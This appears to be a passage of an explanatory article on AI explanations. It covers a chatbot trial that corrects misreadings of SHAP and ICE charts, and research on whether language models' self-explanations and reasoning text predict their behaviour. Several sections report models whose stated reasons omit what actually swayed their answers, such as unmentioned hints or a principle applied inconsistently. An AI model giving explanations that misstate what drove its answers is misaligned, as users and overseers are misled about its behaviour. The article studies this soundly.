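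Results vary widely from study to study. Danielson and colleagues calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from a disadvantage of 0.53 to an advantage of 1.26, and none of the characteristics they examined explained the variation. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* (2020), medical students improved after reading refutation texts, but not significantly more than after reading standard texts. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts through a fine-grained measure* (2025), refutation texts improved people's written explanations but not their answers to true-or-false questions. Danielson and colleagues found no widespread tendency for repeating a mistaken belief to strengthen it, so there is little reason to fear that it will.

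It is unclear how far this research applies to a chatbot that explains a model, because Danielson and colleagues excluded studies in which people learned through dialogue. They also note that single facts are easier to correct than deeply rooted ideas, which may need longer and more interactive teaching. "SHAP values don't show what a change would do" is a single fact, but the idea that a model can treat the same feature differently for different people is broader. The older job changer needs to understand that idea before she advises anyone else.

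### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan and colleagues based their new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this research. Suppose the older job changer is looking at her SHAP values, −20 for the job change and 0 for age, and asks whether her younger colleague would lose 20 points too. The chatbot would take four steps:

1. It identifies what she wants to know, which is how the model treats a different applicant.
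2. It checks whether her SHAP values can answer that. For each type of explanation, the developers have written down what it is for, how the software produces it, and which conclusions it can't support. The entry for SHAP values says that they apply only to the selected applicant, so there is a mismatch.
3. It tells her about the mismatch and the reason for it. Her −20 comes from a comparison with someone over 30 who had not changed jobs, so it contains no information about younger people.
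4. It finds an explanation that can answer her question and tells her why it is suitable. In this case, it could run the model for a younger applicant with and without a job change. The scores are 70 and 60, so her colleague would gain 10 points.

If her SHAP values could answer the question, the chatbot would use them and skip the last two steps.

The chatbot mentions only the limit relevant to the question. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) argues that listing everything an explanation leaves out would be impractical and could overwhelm readers. It proposes pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, and measuring how well they do so.

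If a correction comes only in answer to a question, the reader has to ask one. Someone who is certain that her colleague will lose 20 points has no reason to check. In the trial, participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants before they could continue.

The chatbot also makes mistakes. Xuan and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 questions from the trial and found that the language model, GPT-5.1, had chosen the right tool for 83.

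### Testing the Navigator

The trial used the same kind of credit model as the interviews. About half the 316 participants saw SHAP values and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. One group saw the explanation with a brief note about what it showed. A second group also used a version of the chatbot that pointed out the relevant limit but didn't offer another explanation. The third group used the full Navigator.

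After studying the two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. They saw the same type of explanation as before but could no longer use the chatbot. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer for six of them.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
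|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP values, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Pointing out the limits helped people recognise unanswerable questions, and adding a suitable explanation helped further. These differences were statistically significant. Without a chatbot, people who saw SHAP values scored close to the roughly 28% expected from guessing, even though the introduction had told everyone that the quiz was about whether the chart contained enough information.

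People who used the full Navigator became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On answerable questions, their accuracy was 12.8 percentage points higher with SHAP values, and 13.4 points higher with ICE curves, than that of people who saw only the explanation. Simply answering "cannot tell" more often could not have produced this improvement, because that answer is wrong for every answerable question.

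It is less clear whether pointing out limits on its own had the same benefit for ICE curves. Participants who saw the curves with only these warnings got 49.2% of all ten questions right and 34.3% of the unanswerable ones, which implies about 72% on the answerable ones. The same calculation gives about 76% for people who saw only the curves. If these figures are right, the warnings may have discouraged some readers from answering questions they could have answered from the curves. But the published totals may not be exact. For SHAP values, the results in the table imply overall scores of 44.3% without a chatbot and 71.6% with the Navigator, while Xuan and colleagues give 49.3% and 76.0%.

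### Did people stop generalising to other applicants?

Only two of the six unanswerable questions were about applicants other than the one in the explanation. People who saw SHAP values had to judge whether a feature, such as the on-time payment rate, was the most important one for all applicants. Those who saw ICE curves had to judge whether raising it would raise other applicants' scores. The other four questions were about the same applicant but required information the explanation didn't show.

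Xuan and colleagues give one combined result for the six questions, so the trial can't show how much the Navigator reduced generalising from one person to another. A participant who recognised the four questions about the same applicant as unanswerable, but got both questions about other applicants wrong, would score 66.7%, which is higher than the average for either Navigator group. The Navigator probably had some effect on those two questions, because the instructions for the chatbot raised the same issue, but the results don't rule out that it had none.

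People must have become better at seeing what an explanation leaves out about the applicant it describes, as well as at answering the two questions about other applicants. Going from 0% to 100% on those two questions would raise the combined score by only 33.3 points, and the actual gains were 37.0 points for SHAP values and 44.2 for ICE curves.

Calibrated generalisation also takes more than recognising when an explanation doesn't settle a question. If the older job changer were asked what her explanation proves about someone else, "cannot tell" would be the right answer. But to estimate that person's chance of losing points, she would need evidence from other applicants. The trial didn't ask for estimates like this, so someone who had learned never to generalise could have got all six unanswerable questions right.

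### How much of the improvement came from the chatbot?

People who used a chatbot had other advantages over those who didn't. They spent about 16 minutes on the study on average, compared with 10 for the others. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and included suggested questions. One was whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants, which is very close to a question on the test. A printed page with the same advice might have produced some of the improvement.

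The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups had these instructions and asked a similar number of questions (11.4 and 12.1 on average). With the full Navigator, the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised was 16.0 points higher for SHAP values and 26.3 points higher for ICE curves than with the version that only pointed out limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast, so someone who sees a chart that does rank the features can more easily understand why an ICE curve doesn't.

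No group used a chatbot that supplied the right explanation without pointing out the limits of the original. Xuan and colleagues left this version out because it hadn't worked reliably in the interviews. The trial shows that pointing out the limits works better when the chatbot also supplies the right explanation, but it can't show whether that explanation would work as well alone. The evidence that pointing out the limits adds a benefit comes from the nine interviews and the research on refutation texts.

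The Navigator also had an advantage because its developers had included common misreadings from the interviews in its descriptions of each explanation, and the test covered many of the same ones. A bank using the Navigator for a different kind of explanation would have to find out how its own customers misread that kind.

Participants took the test in the same session in which they used the chatbot, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. Schroeder and Kucera found that refutation texts still had an advantage after more than a month, but only two of their comparisons included a delay that long. The trial also used a single credit task and didn't measure whether people made better decisions or relied on the model more sensibly. Even if the older job changer answered "cannot tell" in a quiz, she might still warn her colleague the following week.

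Most participants in the trial had little technical knowledge, but specialists may need correcting too. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have wrongly claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Participants who saw SHAP values had to recognise a similar mistake when the test asked what would happen if a feature increased.

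### When a better-informed reader is less satisfied

People who used a chatbot that only pointed out the limits of the SHAP explanation rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same type of chart. People who used the full Navigator rated it as more detailed than the limits-only group did. For ICE curves, the ratings did not differ significantly.

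The lower rating may have been a fair judgement, since these readers had just learned what the chart left out. They got more of the answerable questions right than people without a chatbot, so they had not stopped using the information the chart did contain, which would have been a more serious problem. Even so, a company that chose its explanations by customer ratings might remove the warnings and leave its customers more likely to overgeneralise.

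Some studies of similar tools have measured only such ratings. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople found SHAP charts easier to understand with added text, and easier still when the text fitted the context. Experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), people compared explanations of a prediction about a battery's health. They preferred a specially trained chatbot's explanation to an ordinary chatbot's or a SHAP chart, but everyone saw the chart first and the specially trained chatbot's explanation last, so the order may have influenced them.

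Neither set of ratings can show whether people drew fewer unsupported conclusions. In the Navigator trial, the three groups that saw SHAP values did not differ significantly in how easy they found the values to understand, but one group recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions and another recognised 65.7%.

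## Does a language model's stated reason tell us what it will do next time?

Tools such as SHAP and LIME calculate an explanation from a model's outputs. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write its own explanation in ordinary sentences when asked why it gave an answer. Researchers call this a self-explanation.

Suppose the invented lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads applications. The model rejects the older job changer, and when she asks why, it writes, "People who have recently changed jobs have less certain incomes." This reason states a general rule about job changers, which she would have had to infer from her SHAP value of −20 because that number described only her case. The experiments with ChatGPT and school maths showed that people generalise from a language model's answers even without reasons, but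 a reason gives them something more specific to apply.

### Why the reason may not hold

A language model's stated reason may not describe what produced its decision. The model writes both its answer and its explanation by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) to follow the text so far. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model has no access to information about how it arrived at the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the model may be explaining a decision it would not otherwise have made.

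*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is (A)". The hint changed the models' answers, but the reasoning they wrote often didn't mention it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such hints change newer models' answers less often, so this test now reveals less about them.

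Even a true reason may hold for only one input. The job change may have decided the older applicant's case even if the same model favours younger people who change jobs, as the lender's old model did. Language models are also sensitive to details that nobody would think to include in a reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change the output, and that a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

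Readers get little warning that a model's stated reason may be incomplete, because a fluent reason fits the everyday categories people use to explain one another's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

### Inferring the next answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a direct test called counterfactual simulatability. People read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then infer how the model would answer counterfactuals, which are related questions that someone might have asked instead. The score is how often they are right.

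In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked, it said pork belly was not hard to find.

Suppose a reader sees five related questions. The explanation implies an answer to four of them, and GPT-4 gives the implied answer to three of those four. The explanation's precision, in the same sense as a rule's, is then 75%. The fifth question doesn't count, because the reader says she can't tell what GPT-4 will answer, which is not a mistake.

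It isn't always clear which other questions an explanation lets people answer. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought they could also infer how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it could compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told people to infer an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation and common knowledge. Participants also had to pass an exam on the task, so the scores reflect what careful readers can infer from an explanation. Casual readers would probably infer more and be wrong more often.

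The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer made no clear difference. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise, with a correlation of about 0.02 or less.

Chen and colleagues also measured generality, the variety of questions an explanation helps to answer. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". Generality was practically unrelated to precision, so readers can't judge how reliable a reason is by how broad it is.

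The study had no group that predicted the models' answers without seeing explanations, so a precision of around 80% is hard to interpret. The models answered 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If the related questions were equally difficult, someone who ignored the explanations and answered every question correctly would have matched the models about 76% of the time. In a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, precision averaged 89% although the models chose correctly only 67% of the time. Knowing the right answers would not have been enough to reach that precision, but GPT-4 made the predictions in this task instead of people.

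Many tasks given to language models have no single right answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to two such tasks, news summaries and medical advice. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded. Predictions therefore have to be about some feature of the text.

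### Explanations from newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case, using 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a description of a case, chose between two answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its choice. Five language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The two cases came from real datasets and differed in at most two features.

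The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 30%.

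Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. NSG depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always answer a question the same way. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations.

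This is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, but most of that information doesn't seem to depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
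| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were slightly better than an outsider's in every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, which counts against the claim that they have no access to how they decide. But the outsider's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible reason for suspecting diabetes, such as high blood sugar, helps to predict the next answer whoever writes it. The remaining advantage could also come from a model's general opinions about diabetes, which would shape both its answers and its explanations even if it knew nothing about how it decided the particular case.

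An explanation of this kind is least useful when a model does something a sensible outsider wouldn't expect. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. The stated principle applies equally to both cases, so a reader could reasonably have predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue straight again.

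### Explanations and human readers

That study used language models as predictors, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw one question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a related question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then made predictions with GPT-4's explanation shown.

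| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. But people made just 14 more correct predictions with explanations than without, out of 700 in each condition, and that difference could easily be chance. Their confidence rose far more than their accuracy justified. Some of that rise may have come from practice, since people saw the explanations only in the second phase.

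How accurately participants predicted GPT-4's answers depended mostly on how the researchers had altered the question. When they changed only a word of quantity, as in "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?", participants were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. Many simply expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer. When the new question reversed an assumption, for example by replacing a king with a president, participants were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

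Participants also wrote down how they had reached their predictions. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one participant read an explanation that mentioned free or cheap school lunch programmes and used it to predict GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth describe a participant who read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

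In the same study, self-explanations helped language models much more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but those people had passed the exam and were following strict rules. Language models may be reasonable stand-ins only for trained readers. If so, the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured probably overstate how much an ordinary applicant would learn.

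### Training a model to give truer reasons

Doi and colleagues tried to improve the explanations themselves. They used two versions of Tulu-2, an open language model, with 7 billion and 13 billion internal numbers. One task was to judge whether a social media post was positive or negative. To find the word that mattered most in a post, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell:

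$$I(w) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{post}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{post without } w)$$

For "I hate waking up early", the word might be "hate". They then trained the model to use the most influential word in its explanations, in one of three styles. It had to name the word, blank it out, or replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed as faithful if editing the post accordingly did change the model's answer. The larger model improved in all three styles:

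| Style of explanation | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace a word to change the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Often no single word decides the answer. Even the words that the researchers found by trying every one changed the larger model's answer only about 30% of the time, so training brought the model, at 25.5%, fairly close to the best possible score for naming one word.

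The improvement carried over to new situations mainly when the model named words. A model that had learned to do this for social media posts also did it somewhat better for news topics and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also did better when it could name several words. Training in blanking out or replacing words didn't reliably carry over to other tasks or to longer edits. But training in one style did help with the others. A model that had practised only naming words also got better at blanking them out and replacing them.

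This kind of faithfulness still concerns one post at a time. If removing "hate" changes the answer for "I hate waking up early", "hate" is a true reason for that answer, but the same model might classify "I hate to leave this beautiful place" as positive. Doi and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the improved explanations to predict the model's answer to another post.

### Reading the text before the answer

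Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. It often sounds like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "let me break this down", and people tend to read it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of the text affected what came later.

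Researchers collected reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school maths problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so any difference came from the deletion. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

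Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question marked one sentence in the reasoning and listed four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the marked sentence would begin without that influence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice for the earlier sentence it depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model began to work out what to find first. Another earlier sentence, which repeated the numbers in the problem, would be a natural guess, but the model wrote the same thing without it, probably because the numbers were still in the problem itself.

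Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science, experience with AI and more time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. For Qwen-3's reasoning, participants scored 21%, worse than guessing, so their interpretation of the text led them away from the right sentence.

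The test is narrower than the paper's title implies. Deleting a sentence can't reveal its influence if the same information appears elsewhere, as in the sprint problem. The researchers also looked for changes in the next step, but such a change might only reorder the work without affecting the final answer. Participants misjudged how the steps in the text depended on one another, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict the model's answer to another problem.

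Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that people shouldn't treat the text a reasoning model writes before its answer as thought. Developers typically train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't guarantee that the steps before them are valid. The text is also readable partly because of training. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese, and the company reduced this with extra data and filtering before releasing the final model.

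Kambhampati and colleagues discuss DeepSeek's claim that its model had "aha" moments. When a person says "aha", their understanding has usually just changed. They argue that the only difference for the model is that its input now contains one more token. They worry that readers who see insight in such phrases will trust answers that don't deserve it.

In the sprint problem, deleting even a remark that contained no information changed what the model wrote next. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, found that reasoning text can also affect what a different model answers. They gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, partly because they now made the same mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations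 right with no reasoning text, but only 24% with text from a much smaller model.

Pal and colleagues use "generalize" to mean that reasoning carries over to other models on the same question. Evidence of this doesn't show what one model will do with a different question, and neither does their survey of 15 computer science and healthcare researchers. Participants rated the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement between models as clearer, but the survey compared only four kinds. Pal and colleagues didn't ask participants to make predictions from the reasoning, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge.

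Mayne and colleagues offer the best reply to Kambhampati and colleagues. They reached the same conclusions when predictors saw the models' reasoning text instead of their explanations, so the text can be useful evidence of what a model will do even if it isn't a record of the model's thoughts. This doesn't refute the case against calling the text thought, which is about whether the steps lead logically to the answer and whether users can read them as an account of how the model works.

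Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument that people can check. If a model suggests a diagnosis and lists the symptoms that support it, a doctor can judge whether those symptoms justify the diagnosis, whatever produced the list. But she can't assume that the model will weigh the same symptoms the same way for her next patient. To find out, she would have to give it that patient's notes, preferably more than once.
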